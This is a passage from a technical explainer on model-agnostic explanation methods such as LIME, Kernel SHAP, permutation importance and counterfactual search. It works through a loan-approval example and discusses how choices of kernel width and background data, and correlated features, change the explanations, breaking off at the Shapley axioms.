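# Model-agnostic explanation methods in exploratory and production use

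## What model-agnostic explanation is and what production use asks of it

When a lender's machine-learning model recommends refusing a loan, somebody will usually want to know why. The model has learned from past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. It may combine hundreds of decision trees or many thousands of numerical weights, so a loan officer can learn very little about one applicant by inspecting it. Model-agnostic explanation methods work without looking inside the model. They send it altered copies of the applicant's record, called perturbations, and infer from the changes in the output which facts counted for and against the applicant. Data scientists widely use these methods while building and studying models. The requirements are stricter for a system that runs every day and gives explanations to people who cannot check them.

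People also mean different things when they ask "why". *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a lending case with three people. A loan officer wants to check whether the model's recommendation for a particular applicant is justified. A refused applicant wants to know which few factors he could change to be approved next time. A bank executive cares less about single cases and wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors. The officer and the applicant need a local explanation, which concerns a single prediction. The executive needs a global explanation, which describes the behaviour of the whole model. One way to provide a global explanation is to use a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that approximates the original.

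### Basic terms

An explanation is post-hoc when a separate method produces it after the model has been trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) distinguishes model-agnostic from model-specific methods by their access to the model. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method uses internal structure, such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs in a tree. A post-hoc method can be model-specific, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) notes of the usual importance scores for tree models.

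These methods most often produce a feature attribution, a list of numbers that measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. Suppose the lender's model estimates a 72 percent chance of default for one applicant, against an average of 30 percent over a reference group. An attribution might assign 25 percentage points to missed payments, 20 to existing debt and minus 3 to long employment, which add up to the 42-point gap.

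The rows in the reference group are called the background data. Attribution methods need them because most models cannot accept a record with a blank in it. To measure what the debt figure contributes, a method has to remove it, and SHAP, a widely used open-source library, does this by replacing it with values from the background rows, according to its documentation. The choice of rows affects the result. Say the model adds one point for every percent of income that goes on debt repayments, and the applicant spends 45 percent. Against background rows that average 25 percent, debt contributes 20 points. Against rows that average 35 percent and are otherwise alike, the average estimate rises to 40 percent and debt contributes only 10 points, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* recommends a baseline that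 makes sense for the model, such as the median ride for a model that predicts the length of bike rides.

### The 2016 case for the black box

In 2016 the usual way to meet the demand for explanations was to use only models that people could understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued against that restriction in a position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They had just introduced their own model-agnostic method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one input.

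Their first point is that a separate explanation method lets the developer pick whichever model predicts best. A readable model has to stay small enough for a person to follow, and for some tasks no small model is accurate. For example, a short set of rules cannot judge whether a sentence is favourable, because the vocabulary of ordinary sentences is too large, and negation adds a further difficulty. This argument is strongest for text, images and sound. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a readable model trained on a few carefully engineered features is sometimes as accurate as a black box, and preferable when it is. A credit file often consists of such features, so the lender is not the best example for their case.

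Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted freedom in the form of the explanation, because readers differ in what they need and how much detail they will tolerate. They cite one setting in which a user found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. A readable model fixes the form in advance, whereas a separate explainer can give a statistician and a customer different accounts of the same model. The explainer can also use different features from the model's own. For example, many language models represent words as long lists of numbers, but the explanation can still be in words.

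The third advantage is comparison. A company deciding whether to replace an existing model can explain both candidates in the same terms, which is otherwise hard if one is a rule list and the other a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this by explaining how two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a neural network on numerical representations of sentences, classify the sentence "This is not bad." They show both explanations as bar charts of word weights. But in the network's chart, both "not" and "bad" carry positive weight, because the network responds to the two words together and a chart with one bar per word cannot show their combined effect. A reader who did not know this could conclude that the network treats "bad" as a positive word.

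Allen and colleagues note that comparability also lets an analyst check whether the same features are important in several kinds of model fitted to the same data. They add that a conclusion about the world drawn from a post-hoc explanation holds only if the model captures the data well and the explanation captures the model well.

Ribeiro and colleagues listed difficulties with model-agnostic explanation. Local explanations of a flexible model may be inconsistent because the model can use a feature differently from case to case. Incorporating a user's corrections is harder with a black box than with a readable model. Some domains may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and a black box could be unacceptable or even illegal there.

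### Why the methods are easy to install

The SHAP library's model-agnostic explainer, which implements a method called Kernel SHAP, takes a background dataset and a function that returns the model's output for a table of inputs. According to its documentation, the Lime package needs only a function that accepts raw text or an array and returns a probability for each class. Neither package's requirements depend on how the model works. If the lender replaces its decision trees with a neural network that reads the same columns and returns the same kind of score, the explanation code still runs, and the staff see the same kind of chart as before.

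This suits the way companies deploy models. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) of Seldon, a company that makes deployment software, observe in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* that requesting predictions is usually the only practical way to interact with a live model. They describe a design in which one service returns predictions and a second, on request, sends the first a series of modified inputs and assembles an explanation from the replies. A company can point the explanation service at a copy of the model so that its traffic does not slow ordinary predictions.

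Model-agnostic methods need to run new queries through the prediction function, which an outside auditor who sees only a system's past decisions cannot do. Explanation code that still runs after a change of model can also give worse answers. Its background rows may describe last year's applicants, and no error message appears when they go out of date. MLOps is shorthand for the work of running machine-learning systems. *MLOps* (2024), a study of several industrial companies, found that explainers need data management, administration and monitoring just as models do. The companies interviewed commonly monitored their models, but fewer had any explanation tools.

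### Exploratory use and production use

In exploratory use, analysts investigate a model and can check, repeat or discard an explanation. Allen and colleagues list the typical purposes: testing whether a model behaves sensibly, diagnosing faults, exploring data and making discoveries. At the lender, a data scientist might notice before launch that postcode receives a surprisingly large attribution. She can rerun the method, try other background data, fit a different model or go back to the raw records. If the attribution was an artefact, she has lost an afternoon. The consequences can be more serious when she publishes. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, examined 1,151 research articles that combined explanation methods with science and found that 4.9 percent used explanations to propose new scientific hypotheses. Of these, 70 percent relied on SHAP.

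Production use is routine use in a running system. In an appendix, Rawal and colleagues make much the same distinction, between "explainability in production", which aims to explain the predictions of a deployed system, and "explainability in experimentation", which aims to learn about the phenomenon behind the data. They say explanations in production must be computable at scale, because deployed systems affect large numbers of people, while explanations in the laboratory must be robust and consistent, because researchers draw conclusions from them. The distinction is useful, but the requirements don't divide so neatly between the two settings. Judged by who acts on an explanation and what happens if it is wrong, some production uses need consistency more than any laboratory does. *GFGE* (2026) likewise makes the suitability of a method depend partly on the consequences of error.

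In monitoring, engineers watch a running model for signs of trouble. They can check predictions against outcomes, but in lending the outcome may not be known for months, so they can instead track whether the model's reliance on each feature is shifting. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe an alert at Google in October 2019, when one feature of a content-recommendation model suddenly lost importance. An infrastructure migration had cut off much of that feature's data. Claudiu Gruia, the engineer who received the alert, retrained the model, two other features compensated, and the drop in quality disappeared. Taly and Sato were announcing a Google Cloud product and do not specify which attribution method triggered the alert, so the story supports attribution monitoring in general more than model-agnostic methods. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in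 production* describes a comparable service, which scores how well the ranking of features in live data matches the ranking in training data and alerts the customer's engineers when the score falls below 0.90 out of 1.

A false alarm in monitoring wastes some of an engineer's time. A missed fault is worse, because every user keeps receiving poor predictions. Taly and Sato construct an example of a missed fault in which the right answer depends on two features, the model uses only one, and the other changes after launch. The model then gets every case wrong, but its attributions do not change. Single bad explanations matter less in monitoring, because Google's service averages attributions over many predictions.

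Staff who decide individual cases don't have the protection of such averaging. The loan officer uses an explanation to decide whether to follow the model or overrule it, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats this choice as one of the main actions an explanation can inform. In the fraud-detection case in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), a model blocks payments automatically and analysts may override it. The model's precision is 0.71, so about 29 of every 100 payments it flags are legitimate. A misleading explanation can lead an analyst to uphold a mistaken block, which leaves an honest customer without the payment, or to override a correct one, which lets a fraud through. Analysts can compare the explanation with the case file, but they work quickly, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that people often believe they understand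 an explanation when their picture of the model is incomplete.

The refused applicant is in the weakest position because he cannot query the model, has never seen the background data and receives only one explanation. He often wants a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same application with a smaller loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks such explanations closest to what a rejected applicant can use, but notes that they also help anyone who wants to game the model and need not reflect its internals. If the lender blames his debts when the real cause was a missed payment recorded in error, he may spend a year paying down the debts and never dispute the record. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), which concerns the European Central Bank, notes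 that retraining a model can change the explanations of individual decisions. Even an applicant who acts on a correct explanation may therefore reapply to a model that weighs the inputs differently.

### The properties that production use requires

Six properties follow from these uses, though each use weights them differently.

- Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. It differs from plausibility, since a loan officer may find an explanation convincing that is wrong about the model.
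- Stability is how little an explanation changes across repeated runs or nearly identical inputs. Carrillo and colleagues count sampling variability among the drawbacks of model-agnostic methods: the method queries a sample of inputs, and another sample gives a somewhat different answer. An analyst can average over several runs, but two applicants with almost the same file who compare their letters cannot.
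- Speed covers both the wait for one explanation and the computing bill for all of them. Carrillo and colleagues warn of long running times for complex models and for inputs with many features, and Rawal and colleagues offer speed as a main advantage of their own method.
- Usefulness to people means that the recipient decides or acts better with the explanation than without it. A faithful list of numbers may fail here.
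- Maintained software means that somebody fixes faults and keeps the code compatible with current models for as long as the system runs. Commercial services are no exception: AWS closed the monitoring service described above to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it, although existing customers keep access.
- Legal adequacy means that the explanation satisfies the duties that apply to the decision. In the fraud case, compliance officers must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind any single block after the fact, which also means keeping a record of what the explainer produced at the time.

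## How explanations are computed from a model's inputs and outputs

Model-agnostic methods differ in which perturbed inputs they send to the model and how they turn the outputs into an explanation. Whoever runs the method chooses both, often by accepting the software's default settings, and these choices can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. Below, f is the model and f(x) is its output on the record x. For the lender, x is an applicant's file and f(x) is the estimated probability of default.

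### How LIME works

A model's output may vary in a complicated way across all possible applicants but almost linearly among applicants who resemble a particular one. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. Its explanations are the coefficients of a local surrogate model.

LIME describes a text by its words and a photograph by patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each word or patch has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if LIME has removed it, so the original input is represented by a row of ones. The method then takes four steps.

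1. LIME makes perturbations by removing random selections of words or patches, some small and some large. It deletes the words from the text or turns the patches grey.
2. It sends every perturbation to the model and records the output.
3. It gives each perturbation a weight, which is smaller the further the perturbation is from the original.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results.

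O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's inventors, applies these steps to a photograph of a tree frog. The patches with the largest positive weights for "tree frog" cover the frog's face. The network's second prediction was "pool table", and the explanation for that prediction highlights the frog's eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on a green background.

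Formally, LIME's explanation of x is the surrogate g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

G is the set of surrogates under consideration, such as all linear models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, the function πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]², where πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ).

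The sum runs over the perturbed inputs z, and z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes z. D is a distance function suited to the data. The kernel width σ controls how quickly a perturbation's weight falls with distance from x. When σ is small, the surrogate approximates the model only near x.

In the paper, Ω limits surrogates to at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected features by least squares.

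An example in the paper shows why analysts adopted the method. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 percent of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, 99 percent of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which analysts could not have detected from its accuracy alone.

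Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits that come from the form of the explanation. First, the terms chosen for the explanation cannot express some of the model's behaviour. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole image. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful.

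### LIME on a loan file

Numeric features in a loan file, such as income and age, have no obvious "off" value. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles continuous features. The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training records. To make a perturbed record, it picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value within that bin using the mean and spread of the training data there. The feature is coded as 1 if the value lies in the applicant's own bin and 0 otherwise. By default the software makes 5,000 such records. It fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, but with that many records the shrinkage has almost no effect at ordinary kernel widths.

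The loan officer therefore sees a weight for "income between £22,000 and £31,000" rather than for income itself. Ranges are easy to read, but two applicants who fall into the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently. An applicant whose income rises by a few pounds may also cross a bin boundary and get a completely different explanation.

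The bins also make the method less local than its name suggests. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that sampling from bins spreads the perturbed records over an area closer to the whole dataset than to a neighbourhood, and that LIME relies on the weights to correct for this. In the tabular software, the weight of a perturbed record is exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features that landed outside the applicant's bins and ν is the kernel width. Sources disagree on the default width. For d features, Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d), while *Green LIME* (2025) gives ¾√d. With 12 features, these widths are 3.0 and 2.6, so a perturbed record outside all 12 of the applicant's bins has a weight of 0.51 or 0.41, compared with 1 for a record inside all of them. Either default therefore corrects only mildly, and records that share none of the applicant's bins still influence the result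 substantially.

A narrower kernel would be more local, but few perturbed records would then carry much weight. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME needs many more records in this case before the coefficients stabilize, and that a coefficient can vanish at certain widths. *Green LIME* advises a small width where the model is highly non-linear, but adds that a reasonable width is difficult or impossible to specify if the model's shape is unknown. *BayLIME* (2020) likewise reports that there is no effective way to find the best width, and warns that changing it can easily reverse an explanation.

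An analyst can check how well the surrogate fits. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) did this on simulated data with known noise features. For a record in the middle of the range of predictions, the model and the surrogate differed by 0.17, with one predicting 0.30 and the other 0.47. For a record near the top of the range, the surrogate explained only 40 percent of the local variation in the model's output and gave its largest contribution to a noise feature. The paper recommends reporting a measure of fit with every LIME explanation and examining the surrogate's intercept, since LIME's contributions are offsets from it. If the intercept is high, every contribution may be negative even when nothing is wrong.

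### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

SHAP builds on the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff that several players earn together, when what each player adds depends on who has already joined. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player the average of what he adds over all the orders in which the players could join. SHAP explains a prediction by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

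Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With M features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

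Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Its attributions add up to the prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M.

Here φ₀ is the output when no features are present, which in practice is the average output over the background data. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It lets the lender's staff account for every percentage point of difference between the average output and an applicant's output. LIME does not guarantee this, as the gap of 0.17 above shows.

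The formula does not settle how to compute v(S) when some features are absent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over records that share the applicant's values for the features in S. This is a conditional average, and it is hard to estimate, because few records may match the applicant on several features at once. They therefore introduce a simplification. If the features are independent of one another, the values of the present features carry no information about the absent ones, and a program can fill the gaps from any background row. Kernel SHAP then computes

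v(S) ≈ the average, over the background rows b, of f(x on the features in S, b on the rest).

If the model is also linear, the program can fill each gap with the feature's mean, so it needs only one query per set. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background mean. The debt example in the previous section follows this rule.

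Kernel SHAP gets its name from the way it finds the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression would produce them if it used different weights. Write z′ for a row of ones and zeros that marks which features are present, and |z′| for the number of ones. The regression has no complexity penalty, and its weights are

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ],

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| features out of M. With four features, a row with one feature present has a weight of 0.25, a row with two has 0.125 and a row with three has 0.25. The largest weights go to rows where almost everything is absent or almost everything is present, because those rows isolate what one feature does alone or what it adds at the end. LIME's weights, in contrast, simply fall as more features change. For the row with no features and the row with all of them, the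 formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the regression must match the model exactly at those two points, which is how Kernel SHAP guarantees that the attributions add up.

The least-squares view of Shapley values is older than SHAP. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) places it in earlier work on fitting additive models to cooperative games, where different weights lead to different recognisable solutions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's exponential weights and found that the two divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

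With M features, there are 2^M possible rows of ones and zeros, more than a million for 20 features, so Kernel SHAP usually queries the model on only a sample of them. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the derivation establishes equality with the Shapley values only when the regression includes every row. A sample gives an estimate, although simulations by Lundberg and Lee suggest that the estimate can be close even with far fewer rows. TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of tree models, so it is not model-agnostic.

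### A worked example

Suppose a small version of the lender's model reads only two features, missed payments and debt. The applicant has the values x₁ and x₂, both high. The background data is a single row, an ordinary customer with the values b₁ and b₂. Taking each feature from one record or the other gives four possible inputs. The fourth column of the table gives LIME-style weights, which halve for each feature that differs from the applicant's record. The last column gives the output of the linear surrogate fitted with those weights.

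| Missed payments | Debt | Model output | LIME-style weight | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (applicant) | x₂ (applicant) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.87 |
| x₁ (applicant) | b₂ | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| b₁ | x₂ (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| b₁ | b₂ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Relative to the ordinary customer, the applicant's missed payments alone raise the estimate by 0.10, and his debt alone does not raise it. Together they raise it by 0.40, so 0.30 comes from the combination, perhaps because the model has learned that high debt is dangerous only in people who have missed payments before. An attribution has no separate entry for the combination, so each method must divide the 0.30 between the two features.

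The Shapley calculation averages each feature's contribution over both orders. If missed payments come first, they add 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and debt then adds 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If debt comes first, it adds nothing, and missed payments then add 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The averages are 0.25 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt. They sum to 0.40, the full gap between the applicant and the ordinary customer, and each includes half of the joint effect. Kernel SHAP gives the same numbers. It fixes the intercept at 0.50 and the total at 0.40, then finds the split that best fits the two middle rows of the table, which have equal weight.

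The LIME-style regression gives 0.30 for missed payments and 0.20 for debt. The example uses on-off replacement instead of LIME's random draws from bins, to isolate the effect of the weights. The two numbers sum to 0.50, more than the actual gap of 0.40, because the surrogate doesn't have to pass through any of the four points. It predicts 0.87 for the applicant, where the model predicts 0.90, and 0.37 for the ordinary customer, where the model predicts 0.50. The fit is worst at the ordinary customer, who has the lowest weight.

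If a row with one change has weight k and the row with both changes has weight k², the coefficients are (0.40 + 0.10k) / (1 + k) for missed payments and 0.30 / (1 + k) for debt. As k approaches zero, which corresponds to a very narrow kernel, the coefficients approach 0.40 and 0.30, the amounts by which the estimate would fall if the applicant changed one feature and kept the other. When k is 1, all four rows count equally and the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.15, the same as the Shapley values. This match generally fails with three or more features. The kernel width therefore determines how much the explanation describes small changes to this applicant's file and how much it describes an average over quite different files. An applicant who wants to know what would help him needs an explanation closer to the first kind, but may unknowingly get one closer to the second because of the default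 kernel width.

The background row has an even larger effect. Replacing the ordinary customer with (b₁, x₂), who has few missed payments but the same high debt as the applicant, leaves the starting output at 0.50 and the prediction at 0.90, but changes the Shapley values to 0.40 for missed payments and 0 for debt. Filling in the background's debt figure changes nothing, because the applicant's figure is the same. The zero means only that debt does not distinguish the applicant from the comparison customer. The model still uses debt, and the applicant's high debt did harm him, because with ordinary debt his estimate would have been 0.60. If the background contains both customers, the Shapley values are the averages of the two results, 0.325 for missed payments and 0.075 for debt.

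### Choosing background data

Larger models behave in the same way. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a model that adds up its four inputs, which here are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background row of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against another background dataset, the starting value is 20.36 and the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both sets are correct, since each adds up to the model's output of 10, apart from rounding, when the starting value is included. But the second set gives a poor picture of how the model works, and the experimenters could tell that the row of zeros was a good choice only because they already knew the formula, which someone explaining a real black box does not.

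*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) takes the better approach of choosing the background to match the comparison the reader wants. A refused applicant probably wants to know why he was refused when others were accepted. If the background is the whole training set, one of his features may appear to protect him from refusal. The paper instead builds the background from counterfactuals for his own file. This suits the applicant, but the background and starting value then differ between applicants, which makes it harder for the executive to compare their explanations.

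Using a single reference row takes little computation because it needs only one query for each set of features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the result is highly sensitive to the row, and that tabular data rarely has a neutral one. For example, an applicant with zero income and zero age does not represent the absence of an applicant, whereas an all-black image is at least recognisable as the absence of a picture. A larger background sample avoids dependence on one row, but many programs draw it at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. A lender can remove this source of variation by storing and reusing one sample, though it can go out of date.

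### Permutation importance and partial dependence

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain single predictions. When the bank executive wants to know which features the model relies on overall, an analyst can use permutation importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) traces the method to Breiman (2001). The analyst measures the model's error on a set of past loans, shuffles one column so that each borrower receives somebody else's value, and measures the error again:

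importance of feature j = error with column j shuffled − error on the original data.

If the model misclassifies 10 percent of past loans, and 16 percent after the analyst shuffles the missed-payment values among those loans, the importance of missed payments is 6 percentage points. The calculation requires the true outcomes, so a lender can run it on loans that have matured but not on last week's applications.

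Permutation importance measures how much a particular model relies on a feature, which is different from how useful the feature is. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a similar measure, model reliance, for any prediction model, and contrasts it with a common procedure that removes the feature, trains a new model and compares the errors. If a file records both annual income and monthly salary, and a model uses only income, shuffling income would make its predictions much worse. Removing income and retraining would barely increase the error, because the new model would use salary. Shuffling is therefore the better test for an engineer who wants to know what happens if the income feed breaks tonight, while retraining is better for deciding whether to keep paying for the income data.

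Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* credits it to Friedman (2001). To find the partial dependence at a value v, the analyst gives feature j that value in every record, leaves everything else alone and averages the outputs:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v for feature j, record i's own values for the rest).

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. The executive could use it to check that the estimated risk rises steadily with debt.

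A partial dependence curve is an average, so it can hide large differences between records. In the two-feature model above, suppose half the customers have few missed payments and half have many. When debt goes from b₂ to x₂, the estimate for the first half stays at 0.50 and the estimate for the second half rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The partial dependence curve rises by 0.15, from 0.55 to 0.70, although no customer's estimate rises by that amount. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* recommends also plotting a separate curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Where the individual curves diverge from the average, the model is probably using the feature in combination with others.

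### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people in the refused applicant's position. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that he would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The best such statement changes as little as possible. As a mathematical problem it is

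minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) giving the desired decision,

where x′ is the altered record and d measures how far it is from the applicant's own. Wachter and colleagues solve a softened version. They minimise

λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output. They then increase λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. Since a search can stop at a solution that is only the best in its own area, they run it from several random starting points. The different solutions can also be useful in themselves, because an applicant may find one change easier than another.

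The experiments in "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" used slightly more than the model's inputs and outputs. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with Adam, an optimiser that follows the slope of the function it minimises, and that slope is normally calculated from a network's internal weights. A program with only query access can minimise the same function by trial and error, but it usually needs many more queries.

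The distance d strongly affects the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average predicted grade. The data codes race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with ordinary squared distance the search set it to values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Squared distance treats one grade point and one exam mark as equal changes, although grade averages span a much narrower range.

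They recommend a different distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of its typical spread, so a change counts as large only if it is large for that feature. Adding absolute differences also favours solutions that alter few features. With this distance, and with race again forced to be 0 or 1, the search left every student's grade average unchanged. One black student with an exam score of 28.0 received the counterfactual that she would have an average predicted grade if her score were 33.5 and she were white. This is useless as advice, but it is valuable evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race, since no white student's counterfactual involved a change of race even though the same network produced all the predictions.

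A counterfactual and an attribution can lead an applicant to change different features. Suppose the lender in the two-feature example refuses anyone with an estimate above 0.55. Reducing the missed payments to b₁ lowers the estimate to 0.50 and changes the decision, while reducing the debt to b₂ lowers it only to 0.60. The Shapley values give debt 0.15 of the total, yet the applicant could pay the debt down to the ordinary level and still be refused. If the limit were 0.65, either change would be enough, and the search would return whichever had the smaller distance. The search would also need a constraint on missed payments, because nobody can undo one. Wachter and colleagues say that the right counterfactual depends on which features a person can change, but their basic formula does not include this.

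### Correlated features and implausible inputs

Mixing values from different records works well when the features are unrelated, but many features in a real loan file are closely related. For a 23-year-old borrower who has been employed for two years, Kernel SHAP may keep her age and fill in the employment figure from a background row, creating a 23-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model still returns a number for this impossible person, but its training data contains no such examples, so the number depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

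The two-feature model shows how such numbers enter an explanation. Suppose missed payments and debt always rise together, so that every real customer is either (b₁, b₂) or (x₁, x₂). The two mixed records in the table then match no real customer. A second model could agree with the first on every real customer but return 0.80 for (x₁, b₂), where the first returns 0.60. Its Shapley values would be 0.35 and 0.05 instead of 0.25 and 0.15. A loan officer could never tell the two models apart by their decisions, but their explanations differ because the models return different outputs for a record that no real customer has.

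Garreau and von Luxburg explain that tabular LIME draws each feature separately, so the perturbed records don't preserve any of the correlations in the training data. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* adds that a large share of unrealistic records can give the surrogate an unrealistic intercept. A LIME coefficient is usually read as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) question this reading when features change together, as body mass index and high cholesterol do in their medical data.

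Permutation importance shuffles employment histories between people, and partial dependence sets everyone's employment to 30 years, including that of 23-year-olds. Counterfactual search can also recommend a combination of feature values that no one could have. Wachter and colleagues accepted this risk, reasoning that an applicant checking his file for errors can sensibly treat each entry as separate, and that an accurate model of how the features cause one another would be very difficult to build. This defence is reasonable for finding a mistyped figure but weaker when the applicant plans to act on the result, because raising his income may also change his job, tax and debts.

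One remedy is to perturb only within realistic limits, for example by shuffling employment only among borrowers of about the same age when computing permutation importance. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) finds that this avoids most unrealistic records when two features are involved, but underestimates the shuffled feature's importance. If age almost determines employment, shuffling within an age group hardly changes anything, even if the model relies heavily on employment. According to the paper, the restricted version estimates the same quantity as removing the feature and retraining. It therefore doesn't measure the existing model's reliance on the feature, which the analyst wanted to know.

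The corresponding remedy for SHAP is to return to the conditional average in Lundberg and Lee's definition and fill the gaps with values that fit the ones already present. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended Kernel SHAP in this way. They say that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, and in their examples the extended method came closer to the true Shapley values. By "true" they mean the values under the conditional definition, but whether that is the right target is disputed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that filling gaps at random from the background and filling them conditionally give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

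Suppose instead that the model in the example uses missed payments but not debt. It returns 0.90 for x₁ and 0.50 for b₁, and half the customers have each value, so the average output is 0.70. Suppose also that debt always matches missed payments. If the program fills gaps at random, missed payments receive 0.20 and debt receives 0. If it fills them conditionally, each feature receives 0.10, because the applicant's missed payments can be inferred from his debt. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to giving credit to a feature that the model never uses.

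The objection is strong when the purpose is to audit the model. If the unread feature were ethnicity, a compliance officer using the conditional version would wrongly report that the model used it. If she wanted to know whether the model's scores carry information about ethnicity through other features, the conditional version would reveal a connection that the random version would miss. But the conditional version is harder to run, because it requires estimating how every feature depends on every combination of the others, and errors in those estimates carry over into the explanation.

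Aas and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by adding up the Shapley values of features that depend on one another and reporting a single figure for the group. In the two-feature example, missed payments and debt together receive 0.40, whether the model returns 0.60 or 0.80 for the customer who does not exist. The loan officer no longer sees how the 0.40 is divided between the two features, but that division was the part that depended on invented records.

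## What mathematical results guarantee and rule out

In the two-feature example, the applicant's estimated risk was 0.40 above the ordinary customer's, and the Shapley calculation attributed 0.25 of that gap to missed payments and 0.15 to debt. A theorem supports this division, which is one reason analysts often trust SHAP more than LIME. However, the theorem proves less than a loan officer or an applicant might suppose.

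### What the Shapley axioms settle

In its usual modern form, Shapley's theorem sets four conditions, called axioms, on the division of a joint payoff.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the players play two games, each player's share of the combined payoff is the sum of his shares in the two games.

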